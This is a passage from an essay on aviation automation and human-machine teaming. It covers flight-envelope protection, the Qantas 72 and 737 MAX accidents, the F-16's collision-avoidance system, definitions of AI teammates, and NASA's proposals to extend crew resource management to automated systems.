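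The Aviation Safety Network gives the highest recorded loads as 4.8 g and 5.1 g, about twice the 2.5 g an Airbus would allow. Rogers listed the flight among those in which crews had needed or used more than 2.5 g. If this crew needed more, a hard limit might have caused the aircraft to crash into the sea.

The details support that conclusion less well than the totals do. The hard pulls may have slowed the descent, but the sequence does not show that they saved the aircraft. The two peaks came at about 30,600 and 19,100 feet, and the captain regained control only after the aircraft came out of the cloud at about 11,000 feet and he could see the horizon. In the cloud, he did not know which way the aircraft was banked and was moving the wheel left and right while pulling back. At one point he slowed the aircraft to between 80 and 100 knots, when its stall speed was about 155, and had to lower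 the nose again.

A bank limit might also have prevented the dive, if the computers had kept receiving good data. The 747SP had conventional controls, so neither side can prove what a fly-by-wire aircraft would have done. The NTSB blamed the captain's preoccupation with the engine, his failure to monitor the flight instruments and his over-reliance on the autopilot, none of which a different type of limit would have corrected.

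US Airways Flight 1549 is the usual example on the other side. On 15 January 2009, an Airbus A320 struck a flock of geese shortly after leaving New York's LaGuardia Airport and lost almost all thrust from both engines. The captain, Chesley Sullenberger, landed it on the Hudson River about three and a half minutes later, and all 155 people survived. Soon after the bird strike, he had started the auxiliary power unit, a small turbine that drives a generator. This secured the electricity supply and helped keep the aircraft in normal law, with its protections.

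During the final descent, the aircraft flew slowly at a high angle of attack. Just above the water, Sullenberger pulled the stick fully back. US accident investigators concluded that the envelope protection let him do this without risking a stall. On a 777, he would have had to judge the last few degrees by feel and from his instruments while also judging his height over the water.

The same seconds also show a drawback of a hard limit. A feature of the A320's software that damps slow pitching movements held the nose slightly lower than Sullenberger was commanding, so the aircraft did not quite reach its maximum permitted angle of attack. It hit the water hard enough to break open the underside of the rear fuselage. Raising the nose a little more might have softened the impact, but a stall at that height could have been much worse. Much as in Rogers's flight tests, the protection gave a reliable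 result but sacrificed some performance.

### Qantas 72 and the 737 MAX

On 7 October 2008, the envelope protection of an Airbus A330 injured people on Qantas Flight 72, which had been cruising normally at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. According to *In-flight upset* (2011), the report by Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, one of the three units that supply air and motion data began sending false values. The first sign in the cockpit was an autopilot disconnecting, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Beast in the machine*. Two minutes after the false data began, the flight control computers reacted to false angles of attack and pitched the nose down. At least 110 of the 303 passengers were injured, many of them thrown against the ceiling. The captain pulled back on his stick, which at first seemed to have no effect.

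Two of the three units were sending good data. The computers normally rejected a false spike by using the last good value for 1.2 seconds, but they could accept a second spike that arrived just as that period ended. The ATSB (2011) traced the nose-down command to this weakness in the algorithm, and Airbus redesigned the algorithm. According to Australian Aviation's *Computer fault blamed for QF72 Qantas nose dive*, investigators knew of no other such event in more than 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340. They never determined what caused the false data.

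The accident is good evidence for giving pilots an override, since the captain could see that nothing was wrong with the flight path but could not immediately stop the computers from changing it. It is weaker evidence against hard limits in general, because nobody has counted the stalls that hard limits have prevented. Those flights usually don't lead to an accident report.

Qantas 72 is often discussed alongside two Boeing 737 MAX crashes, Lion Air Flight 610 in October 2018 and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 in March 2019, which together killed 346 people. In both crashes, a system called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because one angle-of-attack sensor gave a false reading.

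Boeing added MCAS to the 737 MAX, which has mostly conventional controls, because its large engines made the column feel too light at high angles of attack. Regulators require the pull to keep increasing as an aircraft approaches a stall. Boeing therefore programmed MCAS to move the horizontal tail nose-down at high angles of attack when the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps retracted. This was not envelope protection of either kind. An Airbus limit stops the pilot's command at a boundary, and the 777's requires more force, but MCAS changed the trim, the tail setting that determines how much force the pilot needs to hold the nose up, and left it changed.

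The pilots could stop each movement with the trim switches on the control wheel. But if the false reading continued, MCAS started again five seconds after they released the switches. The Lion Air captain countered it more than 20 times before the crew lost control. On earlier 737s, pulling back on the column also cut off nose-down trim, but Boeing had disabled that cut-off for MCAS. Two switches beside the throttles could disconnect the electric trim altogether. The Lion Air crew did not use them, and Boeing had not described MCAS in the pilots' manuals.

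By the time the Ethiopian crew flew, Boeing had told airlines how to respond, and the crew did use the switches. But the aircraft was already badly out of trim and flying fast, and they could not turn the manual trim wheel against the force of the air on the tail. They appear to have switched the electric trim back on, and MCAS moved the nose down again. Boeing later changed MCAS so that it compares two sensors, acts only once for each high reading, and never moves the nose down more than a pilot can counter with the column.

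An override is of little use to a crew that cannot recognise the problem in time to use it. The 737 pilots formally had the last word, since they could pull back on the control column, trim the aircraft or disconnect the system. But they first had to identify an unfamiliar fault amid several warnings, and then act before the forces on the controls became too great.

### The F-16's late takeover

The US Air Force uses a third arrangement in its F-16 fighters, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System. According to *Auto GCAS*, an account by the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, the system continually compares the aircraft's position and performance with a stored terrain map. It acts only at the last instant before a crash, when it rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g. The pilot can override it, and it returns control to the pilot once the aircraft reaches a safe altitude, as Asia Times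 reported.

The F-16's automatic ground collision avoidance system has to act without the pilot because he may be unconscious. Hard turns can drain the blood from a pilot's head, and a foreign student training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out this way. As his F-16 dived, the system rolled it upright and began to pull up, and he regained consciousness in time to help.

Lockheed Martin credits the system with saving 13 pilots and 12 aircraft since late 2014. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives 12 pilots and 11 aircraft. Both attribute about three quarters of F-16 pilot deaths to flying a working aircraft into the ground, and the laboratory estimates that the system can prevent 98% of such crashes. In tests that ended in 2010, it made 1,670 automatic pull-ups without a failure, according to Air Combat Command. These figures come from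 the organisations that built or bought the system, but a save is easier to verify than most safety claims because the recordings show the aircraft heading for the ground and the pilot not pulling up. The Air Force was still extending the system in 2026, according to its *Airmen work on the life-saving automatic ground collision avoidance system* (2026).

### When the automation should prevail

In 1999, Airbus was considering a similar function for a planned airliner with 600 to 800 seats, which would have climbed by itself after a terrain warning. Rogers called this "unconscionable" if the pilot could not override it. He had known terrain warnings to sound in holding patterns, where aircraft circle at different heights while waiting to land, because the radar altimeter had picked up another aircraft below. An automatic climb there could cause a collision.

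The F-16's system does better on this point because it uses a terrain map and the aircraft's position, so traffic below should not register as a hill. Better information strengthens the case for letting automation override the pilot, but engineers have to check the system's rules as well as its sensors. At Warsaw, the brakes would have stayed off even with three perfect sensors, because the wheels were carrying less weight than the rule required.

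Automation that acts while a crew still has several minutes is more likely to interrupt people who understand the problem. In that time, the crew can compare instruments, try a different setting and talk to each other, as CRM trains them to do. The F-16's system, by contrast, acts when a conscious pilot should already have pulled up, so it rarely interferes with a better plan.

Designers also have to consider whether the crew can undo a wrong intervention. The nose-down command on Qantas 72 injured many people, but at 37,000 feet the crew had room to recover. The same command just above a runway could have killed everyone on board. MCAS acted within minutes of take-off, and each movement of the tail made the next one harder to counter. A needless 5 g pull-up might not hurt a fighter pilot strapped into his seat, but it would injure airline passengers who were out of theirs.

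Finally, the pilot needs to know when the automation has intervened and be able to stop it. A 777 pilot feels the resistance through the control wheel and can push against it. Rogers's button would let an Airbus pilot quickly override a limit based on false data, but it would also let a confused pilot override a limit that was protecting him. The crew of China Airlines 006 might well have pressed such a button, because they believed their attitude indicators had failed when the instruments showed the aircraft rolling over.

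Hard limits are easier to justify than soft ones in a terrain escape, where time is short and pilots achieve more consistent results by pulling the stick fully back. Qantas 72 makes it difficult to defend a limit that the crew cannot quickly remove. The evidence therefore favours something close to Rogers's combination, although nobody has measured how often pilots would use the override by mistake.

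## What would make a machine a teammate and not a tool

When researchers call a machine a teammate, they mean that it has its own part in shared work and adjusts to the people who do the rest. The term does not refer to how much power the machine has. An Airbus flight computer can stop a captain from stalling the aircraft, but pilots do not usually call it a colleague. The distinction matters for CRM because the rules on briefing and challenge assume a colleague who can take part in both.

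### Definitions of a team

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report on military uses of AI, defines a team as a group of members who depend on each other, have their own roles and responsibilities, and work toward a particular goal. An AI system can belong to a team if it takes on a role with responsibilities and can work interdependently. According to the report, a teammate need not be human or resemble one, and calling a machine a teammate does not give it equal standing. In a human crew, one member may command while another navigates, and people can likewise stay in charge of an AI teammate.

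The requirement of interdependence excludes equipment and some groups of people. *Human-AI Teaming Methods and Models*, a chapter of the same National Academies report, gives the example of an infantry soldier who relies on a gun, a helmet and a map. His life may depend on them, but they are not his teammates, because they share no understanding with him. The committee also does not count several people as a team if each reports to an officer and receives separate orders.

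A review by O'Neill and colleagues (2022) added a test of agency. McNeese reports in *Key Criteria and Challenges for Human-AI/Autonomy Teaming* that the teams in all 76 studies reviewed had at least two members working interdependently toward a common goal. At least one member was an autonomous agent with a unique role and a significant degree of agency, meaning that it decided some of its own actions. A program that proposes an action and carries it out once a person approves qualifies, but one that only narrows a list of options for a person does not. The people must also recognise the system as a separate member of the team, so the same software could be a teammate in one office and a tool in another.

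*Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way* sets a stricter standard, requiring social bonding as well as the closest kind of interdependence. Researchers do not always distinguish clearly between teammates and tools. In *Adaptive Human-Agent Teaming*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2025) excluded studies of people merely using an AI-supported tool from their review of 133 papers, but designed their search to include decision-support systems.

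### Four systems compared

A terrain warning system's only job is to sound an alarm when the aircraft is dangerously close to the ground. The crew depends on the system, but it doesn't depend on them. It sounds the same alarm whether or not the pilots have already seen the hill, and it takes no action of its own. Under both the National Academies' definition and O'Neill's, it is a tool, much like the soldier's map.

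The autopilot is closer to being a teammate than one might expect. It has a distinct role, it needs targets from the crew, and the crew needs it to hold those targets while they do other work. It also acts without waiting for approval, as when it captures an altitude and levels off. The National Academies judge autonomy by how independently a system performs a particular function, and count space hardware that puts itself into a safe mode as highly autonomous in that respect. By this measure, even a simple machine can be quite autonomous.

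The autopilot shares no understanding with the crew. On Asiana Flight 214, it started a climb when any human colleague would have known that the crew was trying to land. It also follows a selected rule rather than working out its own course of action, so it arguably has less agency than O'Neill's review requires.

A chatbot, here meaning a language model that only answers questions, has nearly the opposite strengths to an autopilot. It can discuss the flight in ordinary language, which may make it seem more like a colleague, but it has no regular role in the work. If a dispatcher asks how much fuel a diversion needs, the chatbot answers, then does nothing until someone types again. An airline could give it a role by having it review every flight plan before a dispatcher signs. The dispatcher would then depend on it, but it would still never start a task by itself.

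An AI agent that plans a diversion passes the most tests. It has a role and chooses its own steps. The dispatcher needs its fuel figures, and the agent needs the dispatcher to report that one of the airports has no free gates tonight. Under the National Academies' definition, the two could form a team for this task.

Meeting the definition does not make a system good at teamwork. The National Academies describe an experiment in which a synthetic teammate filled one of three seats in a simulated crew controlling a remotely piloted aircraft. It could exchange messages in restricted English, but it did not anticipate what the others would need to know. They had to ask, which delayed their work on each target. The people then began to behave the same way, and coordination broke down across the crew. The same research found that a synthetic teammate that coordinated well could subtly coach people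 to do so too.

### The ten challenges

In *Ten Challenges for Making Automation a Team Player in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Klein, Woods and colleagues (2004) started from what people need from each other when they coordinate and asked how much of it a machine could supply. They built on the linguist Herbert Clark's account of joint activity, which Klein, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) extended to teams in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity*.

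People who work together enter into what Klein and Woods's group called a Basic Compact, an often unspoken agreement to pursue shared goals and keep the coordination from breaking down. Each person puts some short-term aims aside, corrects misunderstandings, and warns the others before dropping out. For example, a driver rushing someone to hospital may turn on the hazard lights to show that he is no longer driving predictably. The autothrottle on Flight 214 gave a much weaker warning when it dropped out.

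Team members also have to be able to predict each other to plan their own parts. People who have worked together for years know each other's habits. Organisations with high turnover rely on written procedures instead, as airlines do for pilots who have never met. Klein and colleagues pointed out that the more an intelligent machine adapts to its user, the harder the user may find it to predict.

Directability means that team members can change what the others are doing when conditions or priorities change. For machines, the paper recommends policies, which are explicit limits on a system's actions that people can tighten or relax without rewriting the software. *How to make automated systems team players* (Christoffersen and Woods, 2002) had already named directability as one of two basic requirements, along with observability, the ability of users to see what the machine is doing and what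 it will do next.

Common ground is the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that team members share. Giving everyone the same information does not guarantee it. Klein and colleagues watched an Army exercise in which a critical event appeared on a large shared display. The brigade commander could not tell whether one of his staff had noticed it, so he called to check. Pilots do the same when they read a new mode aloud and wait for a confirmation.

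The other challenges concern staying coordinated. A machine should keep track of whether its teammates are having trouble, make its own status and intentions obvious, and interpret the signals people give, including pauses and a faster pace. It should be able to negotiate goals and treat a plan as provisional. It also has to direct people's attention to what matters and limit the time and effort they spend on coordination.

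Ice on a wing shows why managing attention is difficult. If the ice makes the lift uneven, the autopilot can correct for it without the crew noticing. The correction grows until the autopilot reaches its limit, and the pilots suddenly have to take over an aircraft that is hard to control. A human pilot would probably have mentioned earlier that he had to keep turning the wheel further to one side. Engineers usually add an alarm that sounds at a fixed threshold, but because the threshold ignores the situation, the alarm tends to sound either too early, when it is a nuisance, or too late.

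In 2004, Klein and colleagues knew of no machine, existing or expected soon, that could enter fully into a Basic Compact as people do. They thought future agents might take part the way a young child or a novice does, interpreting words too literally and missing nuance.

### How far current AI agents get

Language models have made part of that forecast out of date. Few agents in 2004 could really understand their users' signals, but an AI agent today can follow ordinary written instructions and describe its plan in plain words. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) gives a hypothetical example from a finance department. The agent matches each invoice to a purchase order, drafts a memo about any discrepancies, asks for missing documents and schedules routine invoices for the next payment run. It cannot release a payment until a manager signs off.

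Such an agent meets the requirement of directability best. The firm can limit what the agent does alone, and a manager can reject its recommendation or tell it in one sentence to hold every invoice from a certain supplier. Its memos show some of its work, but a memo that reports a price mismatch may not mention a check the agent skipped.

The agent is less predictable. It might handle a hundred invoices correctly and then misread one with an unusual layout. Wang and colleagues list unfamiliar inputs among the weaknesses of current agents, along with a lack of the unwritten knowledge that people bring to a job. That lack of knowledge also limits common ground. A manager who hears over lunch that a supplier is about to go bankrupt has to remember to tell the agent. The agent also cannot notice, as a colleague at the next desk might, that she is approving memos in a hurry at the end of the day.

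Developers can instruct an agent to report when it is stuck, which is one of the duties in the Basic Compact. But the agent has made no promise that anyone could hold it to, so whether it reports depends on how reliably the model follows instructions.

### The dispute over the word

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to calling any AI system a teammate. The National Academies report his argument that designers may be unable to deliver what the word implies, and that users may end up "misled, deceived, and disappointed". He prefers terms such as "supertools" and "active appliances" because they make clear that the system serves people's goals and that people remain in control. A designer who thinks of the system as a supertool can still make it helpful, and isn't limited to imitating a colleague.

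The National Academies committee noted that Groom and Nass had made a similar case in 2007, doubting that robots could succeed as teammates. They argued that people may distrust robots and reject them from the team because robots lack humanlike mental models and a sense of self. They recommended that designers consider other ways of organising people and robots.

The committee replied that military units already work with dogs, birds and sea mammals. After an apartment building collapsed in Surfside, Florida, in 2021, search dogs and drones worked alongside human rescuers, and nobody required the dogs to search as a person would. The committee wanted to judge every member by what it does, needs to know and contributes. It conceded that the AI systems of the time fell well short of being effective teammates, but thought designers would build better ones if they aimed for that standard.

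Working animals are a good counterexample to the claim that only humans can belong to a team. They also weaken Groom and Nass's argument, because a dog learns to respond to its handler's behaviour without a humanlike mental model of the handler. The National Academies nevertheless list the limits of teaming with a system that lacks such a model as an open research question. The comparison is a weaker answer to Shneiderman, because an AI system that replies in fluent English encourages people to expect it to understand a briefing, which a handler does not expect of a dog.

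The committee, like Shneiderman, wanted people to stay in charge and considered it misleading to give AI systems human-like features. It defended the word "teammate" mainly because designers can draw requirements from research on human teams, while Shneiderman worries mainly about the word's effect on users. An engineer could therefore work from the ten challenges and still sell the result as a tool, which would be sensible if calling it a teammate makes users less careful.

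### What the label does to people

In *Can computers be teammates?* (1996), Nass, Fogg and Moon told some of their 56 participants that they and the computer depended on each other. These participants saw the computer as more like themselves than the others did, rated its information more highly, conformed to it more and considered themselves more cooperative. O'Neill's review cites later experiments in which people performed better with a system when they regarded it as a teammate rather than a tool. But greater conformity helps only when the computer is right, and CRM depends on crew members checking each other.

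Wiles and colleagues tested whether managers check documents differently when told that an AI tool, an AI employee or a human employee produced them. They recruited 1,261 managers in finance and human resources, 23% of whom worked for organisations that listed AI agents on an organisational or workflow chart. An executive at a logistics company described one such agent as "technically an equivalent peer on your team", with a job description and performance targets. Whichever label they were given, the managers reviewed the same five documents, which contained deliberate errors.

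Across the whole sample, the label had no statistically significant effect on any of the main outcomes. It did affect managers whose organisation charts already included AI agents. When these managers believed an AI employee had produced the documents, they caught 16% fewer errors than when they believed an AI tool had. The drop was seven percentage points, which implies that they found about 37% of the errors instead of 44%. They also assigned about nine points less of the accountability to themselves and eight points more to the AI system.

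The same managers asked for additional review 44% more often. Since they were also finding fewer errors themselves, they seem to have passed some of the checking to someone else rather than become more cautious. The "AI employee" label led them to treat the AI as a third category, neither a tool nor a human employee, and to supervise it less well.

The subgroup result needs careful interpretation because it rests on roughly 290 managers (23% of 1,261) divided among three labels, and the researchers could not randomly assign organisations to put AI on their charts. Firms that do so tend to be large and enthusiastic about AI, which might explain why their managers responded to the label. BCG's *Why You Shouldn’t Treat AI Agents Like Employees* (2026), a summary from the consulting firm where several of the researchers work, reports an 18% drop and presents it as a result for managers in general,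 a broader claim than the March 2026 draft supports.

In the survey by Wiles and colleagues, managers whose leaders spoke of AI as an employee or teammate were more optimistic about adopting it, but also more worried about their jobs and less trusting of how their organisation would use it. These are correlations, and a firm's plans for AI could have caused both the language and the worry. According to Fortune (2026), managers had hoped that human traits and a place on the organisation chart would help employees accept AI, but the practice proved counterproductive.

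*Bounded Normative Equivalence in Human-AI Cooperation (2026)* compared groups who believed one partner was an AI with groups who believed all their partners were human. Ratings of trust and fairness did not differ significantly. Participants who believed they had an AI partner felt slightly less pressure to do what the group expected. They considered the AI part of the team but saw it more as a tool than as a teammate, and most said they would not blame it for failures.

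This reluctance to blame an AI does not necessarily contradict the shift of accountability that Wiles and colleagues found, because the studies made different comparisons. *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams (2026)* asked people to imagine approving loans with either an AI system or a colleague, and to divide the responsibility for a bad outcome on a scale from 0 to 100. The hypothesis was that people would take more responsibility themselves when their partner was an AI. They might well do so and still take less when the AI has a job title than when it is called a tool. The finding by Wiles and colleagues is more relevant to a reviewer who has to catch errors, and it is a reason for organisations to avoid the employee label until someone repeats the experiment.

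### Team function and team membership

Machines can do a team's work well even if the people on the team feel little connection with them. McNeese, Schelble and colleagues (2021), in *Who/What is My Teammate?*, recruited 60 people online to play a game about emergencies in a fictional city. Three players controlled the police, fire and hazardous-materials crews and had to combine their resources. A tanker collision, for example, required a squad car, a fire truck and a chemical truck. AI agents filled none, one, two or all three of the roles, with ten teams of each kind.

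The all-AI teams performed best, followed by the mixed teams and then the all-human teams. But people in mixed teams rated their team's shared understanding 58% lower than people in all-human teams did, and these ratings did not predict performance. The AI agents could not use the game's chat window, which helps explain the low ratings. The game's events and required resources were also fixed, so the players may have needed little discussion. Shared understanding could matter more in an emergency that the designers had not planned for.

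Saying that a machine performs a team function is a weaker claim than saying it is a team member. A developer can support the weaker claim by testing one function, for instance by measuring how often a system detects an altitude deviation in time for the crew to correct it. To support the stronger claim, the developer would also need evidence that the system and the crew can predict and redirect each other, and that they can restore common ground when the situation changes. A crew may benefit from a machine that performs one function well without meeting any of these further requirements, but reliable altitude callouts do not show that the machine can take part in a briefing or respond sensibly when a pilot disagrees with it.

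## The proposals to extend crew resource management to machines

In 2018, Shively and colleagues, at NASA's Ames Research Center and San José State University, went through the skills that CRM teaches and described how a machine could practise each one. Their proposal, CRM-A, is the most complete of its kind. They wanted airlines to cover automated teammates in CRM training, and engineers to use research on crews when designing those teammates. The paper reports no experiment, but NASA had already tried some of the ideas in simulators.

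### Two-way communication and working agreements

CRM-A relies on working agreements and two-way communication, in which the pilot and the machine can each supply information, ask questions and suggest what to do. An ordinary autopilot accepts a target and displays a mode. Under CRM-A, the pilot could also give the machine information that its sensors and databases lack, and the machine could report how confident it is and why it ranks one option above another. These reports could help the pilot judge when to trust it.

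A working agreement is a rule, set in advance, that specifies which person or machine does what and under which conditions. It is the counterpart of a crew's standard operating procedures. For example, an agreement might let the automation follow a route by itself but require it to check with the pilot before continuing if it detects a possible hazard.

A machine already has the flight plan in digital form, so briefing it on the route is easy. The crew would have more trouble conveying the rest of a normal briefing, such as which alternate airports they favour at each stage and what worries them about the weather. Shively and colleagues suggest a dedicated briefing interface, where the crew would also set the working agreements. The machine could record how each pilot likes to receive information in a profile that is available on every flight deck she uses. If she later did something that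 didn't fit the plan, the machine could prompt the crew for a new briefing.

In 2018, automation typically could not assess a pilot's suggestion, explain its own or compare the two. CRM-A would give the pilot a "scratch pad" for entering a route and seeing the predicted fuel, arrival time and risk. The machine would show the same measures for its own suggestion, along with the alternatives it had evaluated.

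Working agreements cover assertiveness and adaptability. For assertiveness, they list the problems the machine must alert the crew to, although Shively and colleagues leave open how it could get a busy pilot to listen. Adaptability should come more easily to a machine than to people, who tend to cling to a plan. But a machine that constantly recalculated the route would interrupt the pilot whenever the wind shifted. An agreement could therefore have the machine propose a change only if it would reduce cost or risk by a set minimum, or let it make small changes without asking.

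Backup behaviour is harder. An agreement could shift tasks to the machine when the pilot is overloaded, but the overload must first be detected or reported. If sensors detect it, the machine must also alert her to the tasks it has taken over, just when she has least attention to spare. Without an alert, she may not know which tasks are still hers, as happened with the autothrottle on Flight 214. Shively and colleagues suggest a button, a dial or a spoken command so that she controls the timing. That keeps her informed, but she has to notice that she is overloaded and remember to ask for help, whereas in a human crew the other pilot should notice first.

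The pilot and the machine would monitor each other. The machine would check whether the pilot was completing tasks on time and planning far enough ahead, and perhaps track her heart rate and gaze. She would need to see the reasons for its suggestions and some sign that it was still working properly. She would remain in command, and would first receive extensive training in what the machine can and cannot do.

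CRM-A makes an exception for a pilot who is incapacitated or dangerous. *Application of Human-Autonomy Teaming (HAT) Patterns to Reduced Crew Operations (RCO)*, by Shively, Brandt and colleagues, describes a lone airline pilot on approach to Washington who disconnects the autopilot and turns towards the White House, less than 30 seconds away. The automation warns him, locks him out of the controls and steers back on course, although the dispatcher can restore his control. The machine is then supervising the pilot, and the paper concedes that its diagrams of who works with whom had no explicit way to show such a change in authority. The plan also assumes that the automation is right about the aircraft's position, which no agreement written in advance can guarantee.

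### A diversion, step by step

NASA developed the Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner (ACFP), a program that ranks airports for an aircraft that has to divert. It scores each airport by combining ratings on factors such as risk, fuel, distance, arrival time and medical facilities. In *A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task*, Brandt, Lachter and colleagues tested it at a ground station where an operator watches many flights and helps their pilots. Their example of a medical emergency shows how CRM-A's mechanisms might work in practice.

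A pilot radios that a passenger is seriously ill. The operator selects "Medical Emergency" from a list of 13 plays, which are working agreements for particular events. A checklist appears with her tasks in white and the automation's in blue, and the planner gives extra weight to medical facilities and arrival time. It ranks Cheyenne first because its airport is three nautical miles from a trauma centre. Denver is closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre is further from the airport. The operator can see these figures in a table and check the ranking herself.

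The pilot might know that the hospital in Cheyenne cannot treat this passenger's condition. Shively and colleagues use this sort of local knowledge to explain why a machine must be able to receive information as well as give it. NASA's planner only let the operator change the weights with sliders, for instance to make arrival time more important, and run the ranking again. The pilot could not use the sliders to enter a fact about one hospital. If she lowered the weight on medical facilities, the planner would discount every hospital, including the one in Denver that the passenger needs.

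She can still choose Denver, because the planner only recommends. Once she and the pilot agree, she sends the new route to the aircraft, and the pilot asks air traffic control to approve it. The passenger gets to the right hospital, but the planner still has no record of the problem in Cheyenne and would presumably recommend Cheyenne again for the next aircraft.

### NASA's simulations

NASA arrived at these ideas while studying whether an airliner could fly with one pilot and help from the ground. *Human-Automation Teaming*, by Battiste, Lachter and colleagues, describes six experiments. In the first, ten two-pilot crews flew both side by side and at separate stations. When apart, the pilots were less sure who was flying, who was entering an altitude and whether the other had finished a task. For the second experiment, the researchers built displays that showed each pilot's current responsibilities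 and tested them with 18 crews. With the displays, crews talked more and shared more of the information that mattered to the decision. This suggests that software can support CRM between two people, but it doesn't show that a machine can replace one of them.

In the fourth experiment, five dispatchers and five pilots used the planner. They found it useful but had serious doubts about its risk ratings. One of them could not tell whether it was prioritising weather, distance or time, and so relied more on personal judgement. NASA added the table, the sliders for the weights and the electronic checklist partly to address such complaints.

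Brandt and colleagues tested these teaming features in the fifth experiment, with four dispatchers and two pilots. After about three and a half hours of training, each participant ran two 50-minute scenarios, with up to 30 aircraft and about six diversions in each. The planner ranked airports in both scenarios, and participants also had the teaming features in one and a paper checklist in the other. The researchers varied which came first.

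All six participants preferred the version with the teaming features. On a nine-point scale, their confidence that they had chosen suitable diversions averaged 7.83 with the features and 6.33 without, and the difference was statistically significant. They also rated the planner's recommendations as more acceptable with the features (6.67 versus 5.33), but with six people this difference could have been due to chance. One participant said the planner still "needs some TLC to be trusted".

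Strybel, Keeler and colleagues measured the same participants' behavior in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*. Participants reported a lower workload with the teaming features but took longer over each change of flight plan, averaging 101 seconds compared with 64 without the features. They spent the extra time looking at the planner and the map. They looked at other displays, such as the flight instruments and airport charts, for less time (9.6 seconds compared with 15.5), though this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

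The extra time might be worthwhile if the operators used it to examine reasons they would otherwise have missed. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the slower decisions were also better, but their results do not answer the question. The researchers saw glances at other displays as a possible sign that an operator was verifying the planner's advice, so the participants may have grown more confident while checking less against independent sources. A study of six people is too small to settle this, but automation bias would produce the same pattern, and a display that makes the machine's reasons so easy to read could encourage it.

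Five of the six participants used a slider to change the weight on distance when a fire broke out in a lavatory, but only one moved any slider in the medical emergency. Brandt and colleagues write that the map display gave short explanations in both conditions, but the slides on the same experiment by Strybel and colleagues show them only with the teaming features. It is therefore unclear how much explanation participants had without those features.

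For the sixth experiment, NASA moved the features to an electronic flight bag, a portable computer for pilots, in a cockpit simulator. Twelve airline pilots each flew three 15-minute scenarios with the features and three without. They preferred having the features, but their ratings of workload, situation awareness and trust did not differ. Battiste and colleagues write in their paper's abstract that the pilots reported less workload, but the results section does not support this. NASA has continued this work with an exploratory simulation by Dulchinos, Pradhan and colleagues (2024) of a teaming assistant for someone operating several small firefighting drones.

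### Grading a machine as an examiner grades a pilot

Examiners can grade a crew's CRM using behavioural markers, which are observable actions such as stating a plan or offering help. *Using a Crew Resource Management Framework to Develop Human-Autonomy Teaming Measures* (Matessa, 2017) adapts NOTECHS, a set of markers for pilots, to automation. Matessa, who worked at the avionics firm Rockwell Collins, kept the four NOTECHS categories of cooperation, management, situation awareness and decision-making.

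Matessa scores the machine on management, situation awareness and decision-making. The management scale runs from 1, where the machine offers no help, to 10, where it does everything and ignores the human. For situation awareness, a machine scores 1 if it perceives something, 2 if it understands it and 3 if it predicts what it will do. For decision-making, it scores 1 for identifying a problem, 2 for generating options, 3 for selecting one and 4 for reviewing the outcome. A drone that warns its operator about nearby traffic, and avoids it by itself if she doesn't react in time, scored 6 for management, 3 for situation awareness and 3 for decision-making. A ground station that only displays ways to avoid the traffic scored 3, 3 and 2. Cooperation has no scale, and Matessa records only whether it forms part of a relationship between team members.

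In their reduced-crew paper, Shively and colleagues applied the measure to a fuel leak on a flight from San Francisco to Boston. The automation detects a fuel imbalance and alerts the pilot, who asks for a diagnosis. It reports a leak in the left tank, which they rate 1 for decision-making. The pilot then delegates the fuel system to the automation, which opens a valve and switches off pumps to draw fuel from the leaking side. They rate this 9 for management, because at that level the machine decides whether to tell the pilot what it is doing.

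NOTECHS separates good performance from poor, but these scales record how much a machine does, so a high score does not mean good teamwork. Under CRM, a pilot who rearranged the fuel without telling her colleague would deserve a poor grade, yet the machine gets 9 out of 10 for doing the same. A planner that always picked the worst airport would still score 3 for decision-making because it selects an option. Scorers may also disagree. Matessa gave the onboard automation a 4 for decision-making in the fuel-leak case, while the reduced-crew paper, which he co-wrote, gave it a 3. His categories are more convincing as a checklist to help designers avoid overlooking part of teamwork, one of the uses he suggested.

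### A copilot that waits for an answer

Pilots seem to welcome the general idea. Aysen Taylor, an engineering researcher at Old Dominion University, surveyed 77 pilots of highly automated aircraft, and a majority agreed that automation should adhere to CRM rules. In *Development and Initial Evaluation of a Reinforced Cue Detection Model* (2019), Taylor thanks an airline captain for helping to find respondents through his podcast, so the respondents may have been more interested in the subject than most pilots. Pilots might also answer differently after working with automation designed to follow those rules.

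Taylor then used the survey to design an experiment in which a small group of airline pilots answered questions about the state of the aircraft and its automation while flying a simulator. Afterwards, the pilots said the questions helped them, including when a system failed unexpectedly. This result is encouraging for designers who want a machine to prompt its crew, but it is based on the pilots' opinions.

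In *Assuring Increasingly Autonomous Systems in Human-Machine Teams* (2021), Bhattacharyya, Davis and colleagues built two CRM rules into an automated copilot for short passenger flights over cities. The copilot must wait for the pilot to acknowledge what it reports and must leave the final decision to the pilot in command.

In one scenario, tall buildings make the GPS unreliable. The copilot detects that the GPS position differs from the one given by two other sensors, warns the pilot and tells him the other position. It stops using GPS only if the pilot agrees that the GPS is wrong. In the other scenario, the pilot sees a damaged vehicle on the landing pad and abandons the landing. The copilot reminds him about the GPS, proposes another landing site, explains why, and lets him accept it or ask for alternatives.

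The researchers ran both scenarios in a flight simulator and also used formal verification, in which a program checks mathematically whether a model of the software can break a stated rule. One rule barred the aircraft from switching sensors if the pilot rejected the warning. The process uncovered nine errors, including two places where the copilot failed to handle the pilot's reply. Another error let it recommend a switch without checking that the new sensor was reliable. A few simulated flights might well not have revealed these errors.

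Because the verified rule gives the pilot the final decision, the copilot will keep navigating by a bad GPS signal if he wrongly trusts it. A more serious gap is that, in the model, the pilot answers every warning. Bhattacharyya and colleagues left late and missing answers to future work. But a pilot is most likely to miss a warning when he is overloaded, and a copilot that waits for his answer is then of little use to him. The researchers report no trial with pilots. Their method also depends on the copilot's written if-then rules, and they had not yet extended it to systems that learn.

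### CRM rules for AI coding agents

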